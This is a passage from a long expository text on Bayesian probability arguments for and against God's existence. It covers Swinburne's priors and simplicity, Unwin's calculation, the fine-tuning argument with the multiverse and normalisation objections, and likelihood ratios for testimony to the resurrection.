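If, using the book's numbers, God would produce the evidence with a probability of one third and theism ends up at exactly one half, then the probability of the same evidence without God must be a third of theism's intrinsic probability. In the first edition, Swinburne had called it "very, very much lower". If it were a thousandth of theism's intrinsic probability, theism would reach 99.7% and religious experience would add almost nothing. The philosopher Winfried Löffler made this objection. Jäger agrees that a result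 near 100% would be too good to be true, but he finds little independent argument for the values that bring it down to one half.

In 2010, the philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda made two further criticisms and asked for a set of exact values that would support Swinburne's conclusion. He first argued that if simplicity makes things probable, a simple God should be vastly more probable than our complicated universe. Yet if God has an intrinsic probability of 1% and a 50% chance of making such a universe, the universe must have a probability of at least 0.5%, which makes God at most twice as probable. Swinburne (2011), in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, replied that simplicity largely determines the intrinsic probability of explanations, not of everything they explain, so a complicated universe can be fairly probable if something simple would produce it.

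Gwiazda also thought that the intrinsic probabilities of all the possible explanations had to add up to 100%, so they could not all be very low. Swinburne replied that they need not add up to 100%, because before we consider the evidence, there might be nothing to explain. Similarly, the probabilities that John, Brown or anyone else robbed the safe add up to 100% only once the detective knows that somebody did. Swinburne admitted that he was largely to blame for Gwiazda's mistake, because he had sent Gwiazda a misleading email.

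He then supplied some possible values:

| Hypothesis | Intrinsic probability | Probability of a universe like ours if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| God | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Many gods or limited gods | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| An uncaused physical beginning | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| No explanation | Very small | 1 | Very small |
| A different kind of universe, without gods | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
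| Nothing at all | About 0.984 | 0 | 0 |

The posterior probability of theism is its product divided by the total, 0.005 out of about 0.0055, or 91%. Most of the change comes from ruling out "nothing at all", which started with more than 98% of the probability. The likelihood ratio is about 970, which means the evidence is about that many times as probable if there is a God as if there isn't.

These values meet Gwiazda's request and show that Swinburne's position is consistent, but not that the values are right. Swinburne gives God an intrinsic probability a thousand times that of an uncaused physical beginning. If both intrinsic probabilities were 0.01, the posterior probability of theism would be only 32%.

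### How much the prior matters

Suppose that everyone agreed on the evidence and gave it a combined likelihood ratio of 100. They could still reach very different conclusions:

| Prior probability of theism | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The jurors in the Adams case could base a prior on the number of local men. Nobody has a similar count of universes, so Swinburne bases his priors on simplicity. Ostrowick (2017), in a thesis on arguments for and against theism, concludes that simplicity cannot determine the priors Swinburne needs.

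More evidence could make the prior matter less. With a likelihood ratio of a million, even someone who started at 1 in 10,000 would end at 99%. But the ratios for Swinburne's evidence are themselves estimates, and they depend partly on disputed priors, because the probability of our universe without God is an average over the rival hypotheses, each weighted by its prior probability.

Religious belief may not require a probability above 50%. In *Faith and Reason*, Swinburne gives the example of a football fan who believes that Liverpool will win the cup because it is more likely to win than any other team, even if its chance is below 50%. Jäger suggests that faith could be rational under similar conditions. This would be a reason to live as a believer, but it would not show that God probably exists.

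### Is theism simple?

The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in *The God Delusion* that a mind as powerful as God's must be extraordinarily complex. In *The intrinsic probability of theism*, Miller (2018) replies that much of a human mind's complexity is the physical complexity of the brain, and God has no brain. He also points out that a simple theory can describe something complex. Miller is convinced that theism is simple, but he concedes that a mind may need many parts.

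In an essay published by Internet Infidels, Quentin Smith objects instead that theists believe in the same immense number of physical powers as materialists and add an immense number of acts by God. Swinburne's defence is that only the fundamental parts of a hypothesis count towards its complexity. Newton's few laws have countless consequences, but nobody thinks that makes them complicated. If God produces all the physical powers, they are consequences of theism, not extra assumptions.

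Counting properties is also difficult. In *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, Langtry (2011) gives the example of being a bachelor. This could count as two properties (being unmarried and being a man) or four (being unmarried, adult, male and human). If there is no right answer for bachelors, it is hard to see how to count the properties of God. Langtry concludes that Swinburne's general account of simplicity fails, but not that theism is complicated.

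In *Einfachheit und Wahrscheinlichkeit* ("Simplicity and Probability"), Gäb accuses Swinburne of using several conflicting meanings of "simple". Swinburne counts having no limits as simple when he discusses God's power, but having as few as possible as simple when he discusses the number of gods. If the absence of limits were always simpler, it would be unclear why one God was simpler than infinitely many. Swinburne can answer that the number of things and the amount of a property are separate matters, but he then needs a way to weigh one against the other. In *Richard Swinburne, The Existence of God, and Principle P*, Gwiazda (2009) argues that neither mathematics nor the preferences of scientists support the principle Swinburne uses to show that God is simple.

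The philosopher Paul Draper accepts that unlimited properties can be simple but still gives theism a low prior probability. Miller reports that Draper compares the hypothesis that the physical world ultimately comes from something mental with the hypothesis that minds ultimately come from something physical. He thinks they are equally simple, so neither can have a probability above 50%. Theism is a very specific version of the first, since it adds that the source is one person with unlimited power, knowledge and goodness. If theism had a tenth of the first hypothesis's probability, it would have a probability of 5% at most. To avoid such a low prior, Swinburne has to maintain that the other versions are so much more complicated that theism has most of the first hypothesis's probability.

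### Is simplicity a guide to truth?

Even if theism is simple, that might not make it probable. Gäb quotes the philosopher of science Clark Glymour, who observed that simple hypotheses have usually "turned out to be literally false". Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, is more complicated than Newton's. Swinburne replies that simplicity counts only when other things are equal, and that scientists often have to accept a more complicated theory because of new data. An infinite speed of light would be simpler than a finite one, but scientists could predict some observations only by assuming a finite speed. Gäb thinks this reply explains why simple theories fail but gives no reason to trust simplicity. He discusses the view that scientists prefer simple theories because they are easier to calculate with.

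Swinburne's stronger argument is that nobody can make predictions without preferring simple theories. Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and many of them make different predictions about tomorrow. A forecaster who expects the laws of physics to stay the same overnight has already chosen a simple theory over countless complicated ones. People trust their lives to such predictions, so convenience can't be the only reason for preferring simple theories.

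This gives everyone a reason to prefer some hypotheses to others before seeing the evidence, but it doesn't show how strong the preference should be, or that it should apply to things like unlimited power. Golding suggests that simplicity may be a virtue only in theories that people can test. A successful scientific theory leads to predictions that nobody would otherwise have made, and he asks whether theism has done anything similar. Swinburne could reply that theism leads us to expect the universe to remain orderly. However, its main rivals lead us to expect that too. Meteorologists who chose too simple a model would soon see their forecasts score badly, whereas people might never find out if simplicity had misled them about the origin of the universe.

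### Are the pieces of evidence independent?

If five independent pieces of evidence each had a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 243, which would raise a prior of 1% to 71%. But Swinburne's pieces of evidence are closely connected, since laws of nature need things to govern, and human beings need bodies and an orderly world. If the first piece had a ratio of 3, and each later one had a ratio of only 1.2 once the earlier ones were known, the combined ratio would be about 6, which would raise the same prior to 6%. Connections can also make later evidence stronger, so each ratio has to be estimated given the evidence already used.

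Swinburne avoids much of this problem by treating the general features of the universe as one body of evidence, as he does in his reply to Gwiazda. He argues that God wants there to be humans who can make real choices, and that they need an orderly universe in which they can predict the effects of their actions. He therefore assigns a single probability of about one half to all these features together if God exists. He then has to judge how probable they would be together without God, and he can't count each one as additional evidence.

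Miracle reports and religious experiences are harder to combine in this way because they may not be independent. A community that expects God to intervene may produce more of both, whether or not God exists.

### Stephen Unwin's 67%

Stephen Unwin, a risk consultant in Ohio who had once worked on quantum gravity, was much more willing to use exact numbers. In *The Probability of God* (2003), he used Bayes' theorem to calculate a 67% probability that God exists. He told Times Higher Education, "I don't think anyone has used it for any higher purpose before," but Swinburne had applied the theorem to God's existence in 1979.

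Unwin started at 50% because he thought this represented "maximum ignorance". He then chose a likelihood ratio for each of six kinds of evidence from a scale with only five values: 10, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Shermer (2004), in *God’s Number Is Up*, kept the same starting point but chose his own ratios. The table shows both sets:

| Evidence | Unwin's ratio | Unwin's probability so far | Shermer's ratio |
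|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise goodness | 10 | 91% | 0.5 |
| People do evil | 0.5 | 83% | 0.1 |
| Nature causes suffering | 0.1 | 33% | 0.1 |
| Prayers seem to be answered | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Miracles such as the resurrection | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| People have religious experiences | 2 | 67% | 0.1 |

Thomas's *Book Review* describes how Unwin chose his ratios. He gave goodness a 10 because he thought it could be no more than a practical arrangement without God. Studies of prayer were inconclusive, so he relied on his own view of prayer. He gave miracles a 1 because he thought other systems could explain them as well as theism. If he had given goodness a 2, his final probability that God exists would have been 29%.

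Unwin's six ratios multiply to exactly 2, so all the evidence only doubles the odds he started with. By his calculation, a prior of 10% would give 18%, and a prior of 75% would give 86%. Someone with no evidence either way doesn't have to start at 50%. If they treated "no god", "one God" and "several gods" as equally probable, they would start at 33% and finish at 50% with the same combined ratio.

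Unwin also treated the six kinds of evidence as independent, although answered prayers overlap with religious experiences, and recognising goodness overlaps with recognising evil. He acknowledged that his result "has a subjective element", but he published his inputs, so readers can replace them with their own, which is harder to do with Swinburne's book.

Shermer mistakenly put the probability of God at 2%. His ratios multiply to 0.00025, which gives about 0.025%. He explains goodness and religious belief by evolution and social life, so he thinks they count against God, whereas Unwin thinks they count in favour. Someone who accepted Shermer's ratios would have to start more than 99.97% sure that God exists to finish at 50%.

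## The fine-tuning of physical constants as evidence for God

Physicists can measure the mass of an electron or the strength of gravity, but current theories do not explain why these constants have the values they do. Many physicists think that life could not have existed anywhere if some of the values had been slightly different. Swinburne and other philosophers count this "fine-tuning" as evidence that God chose the values. Their argument begins with calculations that any physicist can check, which gives it a firmer starting point than arguments from miracles or religious experience. However, it is hard to turn those calculations into probabilities because nobody has observed more than one universe.

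### How much the constants could vary

According to *Cosmological fine-tuning* (Lewis, Barnes and Goff, 2025), the standard theories of particle physics and cosmology contain 31 such numbers. One of them sets the strength of the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives particles such as electrons and quarks their mass. Doubling it would make these particles twice as heavy. If the field were too strong, protons and neutrons would not stick together, and the only possible atom would be hydrogen. If it were too weak, hydrogen atoms would turn into neutrons, leaving no atoms. The theory allows values up to the Planck scale, the energy beyond which current physics no longer applies. Less than 1 part in 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) of that range permits any significant complexity.

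Another example is the cosmological constant, which measures the dark energy that makes the universe expand faster and faster. Estimates based on quantum theory are about 10¹²⁰ times larger than the value astronomers observe. With that much dark energy, matter would have thinned out before atoms could form. But stars could still form with ten or even a hundred times as much dark energy as there is, so the constant counts as fine-tuned only in comparison with the vast range that the theory seems to allow.

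Physicists disagree about these ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* puts the mismatch in dark energy at a factor of between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹²³, depending on the assumptions. The physicist Fred Adams thinks a fairly wide range of constants would permit life, and that a universe with less dark energy and slightly weaker gravity might have been more hospitable than ours. Victor Stenger, another physicist, objected that researchers usually change one constant at a time, although changing a second might undo the damage. Luke Barnes replied that studies varying several constants together suggest only a small share of combinations permit life.

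*The Fine-Tuning Argument* (Landsman, 2015) suggests that life is fine-tuned to the universe and not the other way round. This explains adaptations such as the gills of fish well, but it works less well for a universe containing only neutrons, because evolution cannot begin without chemistry.

The laws of physics may matter more than the constants. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) argues that life like ours has to meet many conditions, while physics has few constants to adjust. Ten equations with three unknowns usually have no solution, and in the same way, under most possible laws, no choice of constants would permit life. If this is right, it is more puzzling that our laws permit life for any values of the constants than that the constants have those values. It is even less clear how to assign probabilities to laws than to constants.

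### An enormous likelihood ratio

In its usual form, the argument compares theism with the hypothesis that there is one universe and no God:

likelihood ratio = probability of life-permitting constants if God exists ÷ probability of life-permitting constants if there is one universe and no God

Swinburne thinks the probability that God would make a universe suitable for intelligent life is at least one half. If the probability of such a universe under the rival hypothesis is 1 in 10¹⁶, as the Higgs field might suggest, the likelihood ratio for theism is at least 5 million billion. Someone who started by giving theism a 1 in a million chance against this rival would end up almost certain of theism.

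The philosopher Michael Rota points out that the argument can work even if the probability that God would make such a universe is very low. If that probability were only 1 in a billion, the ratio would still be 10 million, enough to raise the same prior from 1 in a million to 91%.

In *The fine-tuning argument*, Bradley (2002) argues that Swinburne's method cannot single out the traditional God from the many possible designers who would want life. For example, a designer who was powerful but not perfectly good might be just as likely to choose our constants. The likelihood ratio between that designer and God would then be 1, so their relative probability would depend only on their priors, which Swinburne bases on simplicity.

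Recent papers have added to the list of rivals. Lewis and colleagues discuss a God of limited power who is identical with the universe. *Simulations all the way up!* (2026) argues that atheists who accept this kind of reasoning should believe they live in a computer simulation.

### Probabilities for a single universe

We can calculate a base rate for tornadoes from the 2,803 occasions Finley recorded, but we can't count how many godless universes permit life. The laws of physics don't supply a probability either, since they don't describe a process that set the constants. On the usual view of what is physically possible, the actual values had a probability of 1, because any others would violate those laws.

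Defenders therefore treat the probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief for someone who knows the form of the laws but not the constants. Barnes (2021), in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life*, derives them from the way physicists test theories that leave a number open. A theory gets less credit if it fits the data only for a few of the values it allows. If all the allowed values are equally probable, the calculation is simple:

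probability of life-permitting constants = width of the life-permitting range ÷ width of the allowed range

A calculation like this can go wrong when physicists don't yet know where a number comes from. In 1734, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli worked out that if the orbits of the six known planets were tilted at random, the chance of their lying so nearly in one plane was about 1 in 370,000. Isaac Newton had credited God with the arrangement. Bernoulli suspected a physical cause, and astronomers later found that the orbits line up because the planets formed from a single rotating disc. Bernoulli was right to reject chance, but anyone who had considered only chance and God would have wrongly concluded that God arranged the orbits.

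Physics may already have explained one apparent case of fine-tuning. The density of the early universe had to be extremely close to a critical value, or the universe would have collapsed or thinned out before stars could form. Many cosmologists think that inflation, a very brief and rapid expansion, would have brought the density close to that value automatically. Hincks (2025), in *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?*, accepts that inflation may explain some of the fine-tuning but sees no evidence that physicists can explain all of it in this way. He calls the probabilistic argument for God "a mixed bag".

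The probability that God would choose life-permitting constants is no easier to establish. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that people recognise design from their experience of what human designers do, and that this experience becomes less useful the less a designer resembles a human. Swinburne has to rely instead on what a perfectly good being would have reason to do.

Defining the designer as someone who wants life and can produce it makes the probability of life-permitting constants 1, but moves the problem to the prior probability. If 1 in 1,000 possible designers wants life, the narrower hypothesis makes the evidence 1,000 times as probable but has a prior 1,000 times lower.

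Some theists explain suffering by saying that humans cannot expect to know God's reasons for permitting it. It then seems inconsistent for them to be confident that God would want life. Boyce (2026), in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument*, argues that they can hold both positions.

### The normalisation problem

In *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001) raised an objection known as the normalisation problem. If a constant could be any positive number, the intervals of width 1 in which it might fall cannot all be equally probable. There are infinitely many of these intervals, so their probabilities would add up to infinity if each were above zero, however small, and to zero if each were zero, but the total must be 1.

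If a finite range has probability zero because it is negligible compared with an infinite one, then so does every other finite range. The probability would be zero whether life could exist with any value from 1 to a trillion trillion or only with a value between 1 and 1.001. Discovering that the range is narrow would therefore add nothing to the argument. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005) conclude in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* that even if the universe is fine-tuned, it does not follow that it is improbable.

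The most common reply is that the range has limits. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* (Fumagalli, 2025) reviews several ways to set them, including the Planck scale, beyond which the standard theories no longer make mathematical sense. The figure of 1 in 10¹⁶ for the Higgs field already uses this limit. With a limit, the probabilities add up to 1, and a narrow range is less probable than a wide one. However, the failure of current theories beyond the Planck scale isn't evidence that the constant could really have had any value up to that point.

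A second reply is that the values need not be equally probable. If the first interval has a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the total is 1 even though the range never ends. But anyone who uses such a pattern has to justify it, and the choice of pattern can greatly affect the result.

Suppose a constant could lie anywhere from 1 to 10¹⁶, and life requires a value between 1 and 10. If intervals of equal width are equally probable, the chance of a life-permitting value is about 1 in a million billion. If each tenfold range is equally probable, so that the constant is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, the chance is 1 in 16. The physics is the same in both cases, but in the second the likelihood ratio for theism could be at most 16.

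Fumagalli also mentions infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Some mathematicians use them to give every possibility in an infinite range a tiny probability without the total exceeding 1, but this doesn't show which possibilities should get a higher probability than others.

Finally, in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (2017), Barnes argues that the normalisation problem affects tests of any theory with an adjustable constant. Physicists still test such theories, so he thinks the problem cannot be a reason to reject only the fine-tuning argument. This is a fair point, but physicists who begin with a badly chosen range can make new predictions and collect more data, whereas the fine-tuning argument has only one set of constants to work with.

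### The firing squad

If the constants had not permitted life, nobody would be here to notice. Sober argues that this makes the evidence worthless. Given that we exist, the constants were certain to permit life whether or not God chose them, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The way people make observations can make evidence worthless. A fisherman whose net has holes 10 cm wide will catch no small fish however many are in the lake, so his catch is not evidence that the lake has none.

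The philosopher John Leslie replied to this kind of objection with a story about a firing squad. All the marksmen fire, and the prisoner finds himself still alive. He could not have observed that he was dead, but he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Suppose the chance that they would all miss by accident is 1 in a million, and that 1 squad in 10,000 plans to spare the prisoner. Given that he survived, a plan is about 100 times as probable as an accident. If he reasoned as Sober does, he would take his survival for granted and still put the chance of a plan at 1 in 10,000.

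The fisherman was going to pull up his net whatever was in the lake, and the net could never have caught the small fish. The prisoner, however, might easily have made no observation at all, so the fact that he made one is evidence. The same seems true of people in a universe that might have contained nobody.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Weisberg replies to Sober that the selection effect means only that *if* we exist, the constants must permit life. Weisberg argues that Sober gets a likelihood ratio of 1 only because he also assumes that we do exist.

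This reply has the awkward consequence that, to treat the existence of life as evidence, one has to ask what someone would believe if they didn't yet know that any life existed, including their own. The philosopher Bradley Monton notes that such a person could not use the Bible's accounts of Jesus to set the prior probability of theism, because those accounts already imply that life exists.

John Roberts and Roger White avoid the problem by using as evidence the recent discovery that life has narrow physical requirements, rather than the long-known fact that life exists. White argues that this discovery supports design even for someone who already accepts that life exists. Fumagalli draws the weaker conclusion that it supports some explanation other than chance, which could be design, a multiverse or undiscovered physics. Weisberg objects that once we know life exists, learning that it depends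 on fine-tuning gives us no further reason to believe in a designer. A God who wanted life could also have chosen laws under which almost any constants would allow it, so it isn't obvious why narrow requirements should be evidence for God.

### The multiverse and the inverse gambler's fallacy

The main scientific alternative to design is the multiverse, a vast collection of universes with different constants. If 1 universe in 10¹⁶ permits life and there are 10¹⁷ of them, the chance that at least one permits life is more than 99.99%. Living things could only find themselves in a universe that permits life. Physicists have other reasons to consider a multiverse. Some versions of inflation would produce endless separate regions, and string theory allows an enormous number of sets of constants.

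The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White object that fine-tuning is not evidence for a multiverse. A gambler who walks into a casino, sees someone roll a double six and concludes that the dice have been rolling all evening commits the inverse gambler's fallacy. The chance of a double six on that roll is 1 in 36 however many other rolls there have been, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Hacking and White argue that other universes likewise make no difference to the chance that *this* one would permit life.

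Now suppose the gambler waits outside, and the staff let him in only when somebody rolls a double six. The chance of at least one double six is 94% in 100 rolls but less than 3% in a single roll. Being let in therefore favours 100 rolls over one by a ratio of about 34. Defenders of the multiverse think our situation resembles this one, because we could not have found ourselves in a universe without life. Critics answer that nobody was waiting to enter whichever universe could support life.

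Hacking and White object that fine-tuning is no evidence for a multiverse. Their objection assumes that our universe could have had different constants. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, argues that the multiverse of inflation and string theory supports this assumption. If so, the physics that makes a multiverse plausible also supports the objection. Boyce and Swenson, in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse*, go further and argue that if Hacking and White are right, fine-tuning tends to favour a single universe.

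None of this would rule out a multiverse, because other evidence might support one. The philosopher Simon Friederich doubts that physicists will find such evidence for a particular multiverse theory. But if they did, the probability of life-permitting constants without God could be high, and fine-tuning would be much weaker evidence for theism.

Swinburne thinks the loss would be small. He argues that God would have reason to create a multiverse, and that an uncaused multiverse would be a very complex assumption. Holder (2002), in *Fine-tuning, multiple universes and theism*, rejects the charge of fallacy but still prefers design because he thinks it is simpler. With both replies, the dispute is again about simplicity rather than the constants.

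Physicists have not settled on either a multiverse or intelligent design as the explanation for fine-tuning. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper et al., 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people, mostly physicists, to an online questionnaire. The most popular view, chosen by 26%, was that the constants are brute facts that need no explanation. The multiverse and intelligent design together got 28.8%. In the much smaller *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), 33% chose brute facts and 24% chose a multiverse. Respondents to the online survey volunteered, so its percentages may not represent physicists in general.

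### Norton on neutral evidence

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, questions whether the constants should have probabilities at all. The ace of hearts has a probability of 1 in 52 only if somebody shuffles the deck and deals a card. Similarly, if physicists knew that a random process had set the constants and spread them over a wide range, they would have good reason to expect a value outside any one small interval. But they know of no such process, so their evidence gives them no reason to expect a value either inside or outside that interval.

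Probabilities cannot express this kind of neutrality. A probability of 1 in 10¹⁶ that a constant lies in the life-permitting range implies near certainty that it lies elsewhere, and nobody has evidence for that. Norton proposes giving every undecided possibility the same neutral degree of support. This degree of support is not a probability, and a combination of several undecided possibilities gets no more support than each one alone.

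He illustrates the danger with a constant that could take any value from an infinite list. Somebody with no relevant evidence arbitrarily gives the 135th value a probability of 0.00095 and the 136th a probability of 0.00005. Later, evidence rules out every value except these two. Bayes' theorem now gives the first a probability of 95%, although none of the evidence favors it over the second, so the apparent knowledge comes entirely from the arbitrary starting numbers.

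If Norton is right, one of the two numbers in the fine-tuning argument's likelihood ratio does not exist. He thinks that calling neutral support "low probability" creates "an unwarranted demand for explanation", because physicists usually look for an explanation when something improbable happens. He allows that the constants may need an explanation, but thinks the demand for one has to rest on something other than low probability. He suspects that facts often seem to need explaining urgently only after somebody has found a theory that explains them.

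Fumagalli replies that current theories may favour some values of the constants over others without determining them. He also argues that a fact calls for explanation when it would be extremely improbable by chance but much more probable on some plausible alternative. If a monkey typed all 5,020 letters of the first canto of Dante's *Inferno*, we should suspect that somebody had interfered. Any other string of 5,020 letters is just as improbable by chance, but most are no more probable if somebody has interfered.

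The example is convincing partly because people know how keyboards work and how many strings of letters are possible, and can therefore calculate what random typing would produce. Norton objects that nobody knows anything comparable about the constants, so the example depends on the kind of probability he disputes.

Cory Juhl, another philosopher, doubts that life's sensitivity to the constants is surprising. He argues that anything complicated depends on many separate facts. Even a pebble in a back yard does, and nobody treats the pebble as evidence for God. Fumagalli answers that intelligent life differs from pebbles because it can explore the universe and make moral decisions. If this makes life valuable, a good God would have a reason to choose constants that permit it. But the value of life does not show how probable those constants would be without God.

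## Testimony to a miracle: the argument over the resurrection of Jesus

Of the religious arguments, the one that Jesus rose from the dead is most like a court case, because it relies on witnesses. According to the New Testament, several women found his tomb empty, and his disciples talked and ate with him over forty days. Paul, who had been persecuting Christians, joined them after what he took to be a vision of Jesus. As with an alibi, one can ask whether these people were lying or mistaken, but a resurrection would be a miracle rather than an ordinary event.

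### Hume's maxim

David Hume thought of his argument against miracles in the 1730s, while a Jesuit at a French college was telling him about a miracle he said had happened there. The Jesuit objected that the argument would work equally well against the Gospels, and Hume politely accepted this as an answer.

In the version of his argument that he published in 1748, Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. All our experience of dead people staying dead counts against a report that one of them came back to life. We also have plenty of experience of people lying and making mistakes. Hume's maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. He would weigh the two miracles against each other and "always reject the greater miracle".

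Hume then argued that no actual report had passed this test. He claimed that no miracle had ever had enough witnesses of good sense, education and integrity. He added that people enjoy tales of wonders, that such tales are most common among "ignorant and barbarous nations", and that the miracles of rival religions discredit one another.

In Bayesian terms, testimony makes a miracle more probable than not only if:

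likelihood ratio of the testimony > prior odds against the miracle

Suppose the odds against a miracle are a million to one. Suppose also that a witness would certainly report the miracle if it happened, and would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it if it didn't. Her testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, which reduces the odds against the miracle to 100 to 1.

The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), thinks this reading makes the maxim true but trivial. The maxim then means only that testimony makes a miracle credible when it makes the miracle more probable than not. The Christians Hume was arguing against already accepted that they needed very strong evidence, and some of them thought they had it.

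The Hume scholar Peter Millican finds more in the maxim in *Hume's Maxim against Miracles* (2017). He thinks Hume assumed that each kind of testimony, defined by such things as the number and character of the witnesses, has a typical rate of falsehood whatever event it reports. One could then compare that rate directly with the rarity of the event.

This comparison sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says that number 79 won. Her mistakes are a thousand times as common as wins for number 79, but she is still 90% likely to be right, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 9,999 other numbers. Suppose instead that she reports the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 999 black balls and one white one. If she says "white", the chance that she is right is only 1 in 112, because every mistake about a black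 ball makes her report a white one. Earman uses both cases and concludes that miracle reports could resemble either. A report of a resurrection is more like the second if many lies and mistakes would lead to the same story.

### The power of many witnesses

Hume imagined that all the doctors and courtiers of Elizabeth I testified that she had died, spent a month in her grave and then returned to rule England for three years. He said he would not have "the least inclination" to believe them. Earman mainly criticizes Hume for underrating what many independent witnesses can establish. The mathematician Charles Babbage had made the same point in the 1830s.

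The likelihood ratios of independent witnesses multiply, like those of the two smoke alarms, so the witnesses need not be very reliable. Suppose each would report the miracle 90% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it didn't. Each has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but 52 of them would raise a prior probability of 1 in a billion to above 50%, and enough of them would do the same for any prior above zero.

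Earman is not defending Christianity, and says he finds its doctrines unattractive. He says he would not believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people reported them, because television may have made their stories alike. He suspects that religious excitement makes witnesses to miracles similarly unreliable. But he calls this a personal opinion that would need detailed investigation, whereas Hume presented his doubts as a philosophical principle.

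### How the McGrews reach 10⁴⁴

Timothy and Lydia McGrew, two of the three philosophers who raised the normalisation problem for fine-tuning, applied this kind of arithmetic to the resurrection. In *The Argument from Miracles* (2009), they compare the hypothesis that Jesus rose with the hypothesis that he did not:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The women's reports of the empty tomb and of seeing Jesus | 100 |
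| The testimony of 13 male disciples, and their willingness to die for it | 1,000 each, or 10³⁹ together |
| Paul's conversion | 1,000 |
| All the evidence, if independent | 10⁴⁴ |

A ratio of 10⁴⁴ would raise a prior probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰ to 99.99%. The McGrews leave the prior open, so they do not claim that the resurrection is this probable. They claim that the evidence favours it enormously.

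The 13 disciples are the twelve apostles, with Matthias replacing Judas, and James the brother of Jesus. The McGrews give each disciple a ratio of 1,000 because they think the other explanations of his testimony are so poor. A fraud would have brought him persecution instead of wealth or power. A hallucination would have had to include long conversations and shared meals, and to fit what his companions saw and did. People do die for false ideologies, but the McGrews think people much more rarely die for claiming to have seen something they did not see.

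The McGrews assume that the Gospels and Acts come from disciples or people who knew them, are as reliable as other histories on ordinary matters, and accurately report what the disciples claimed. Many scholars dispute these assumptions. In September 2025, the McGrews withdrew their endorsement of research by Gary Habermas that they had cited as evidence of wide agreement about the disciples' testimony. They now doubt that most sceptical scholars accept the traditional account of what the disciples said, but maintain that they can defend that account without such agreement.

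Nearly all of the 10⁴⁴ comes from the 13 disciples. If they counted as a single witness, the total would be 10⁸. The size of the result therefore depends mainly on whether their ratios should be multiplied. Multiplying was the mistake made with the two cot deaths in the Clark case.

### What one shared mistake does

Suppose ten witnesses say that an event happened. Each was certain to say so if it did and had a 10% chance of saying so if it didn't, so each one's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the witnesses are independent, these ratios multiply to 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

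Now suppose that, if the event did not happen, there is a 1% chance that something misled all of them. They might have heard the same rumour or seen the same trick. The probability that all ten testify falsely is then:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1¹⁰, or almost exactly 1%

The combined ratio is therefore about 100. Adding more witnesses barely changes it:

| Witnesses | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 1% chance of a shared mistake |
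|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 |

After the third witness, the only way to make the case much stronger is to show that the chance of a shared mistake is below 1%.

Witnesses can share a mistake without meeting. In a thought experiment from Arif Ahmed's *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015), hundreds of sensible people sit in sealed cells facing a stage, and each writes down that a man walked across a tank of water. *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) explains why Ahmed still doesn't count their reports as independent. Once a trick has fooled the first few people, it is probably good enough to fool the next. If a trick that good was a thousand times as probable as a miracle to begin with, it will remain so after hundreds of identical reports. A different kind of witness, such as someone underneath the tank,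 would be more useful.

Additional witnesses who agree can make a conclusion less probable. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models identity parades in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It assumes that 1% of parades are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise it to about 94%, but thirteen raise it to only about 52%. Thirteen witnesses would hardly ever all pick even a guilty suspect in a fair parade, so their agreement suggests that the parade was biased. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom the judges had unanimously condemned to death.

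### Did the disciples' influence on each other weaken the case?

The McGrews agree that the disciples were not independent, since they knew each other and probably encouraged each other. But they argue that this strengthens the case, because the testimonies fit together better if Jesus rose than if he did not. In their view, a liar who heard that another had died for their story would probably confess to save himself, while someone who had really met the risen Jesus would be more likely to take courage from a friend's example. They conclude that multiplying the ratios understates the evidence.

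*Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy?*, a 2025 article, makes a similar argument but adds time as a factor. It adapts a method for assessing conspiracy theories, using the number of witnesses and how long they kept to their story to judge whether they were sincere, though sincere witnesses can still be mistaken.

The McGrews' argument gives good reason to doubt a deliberate conspiracy, but it cannot by itself justify a ratio of 10³⁹. The probability that all 13 would testify if Jesus rose is at most 1, so the probability that they would all testify if he did not rise must be at most 1 in 10³⁹ for the ratio to be that high. That is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 130 times in a row. This limit applies however the disciples influenced each other. If there was even a 1 in a billion chance of a shared mistake that would have led all of them to testify as they did, their combined ratio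 could not exceed a billion.

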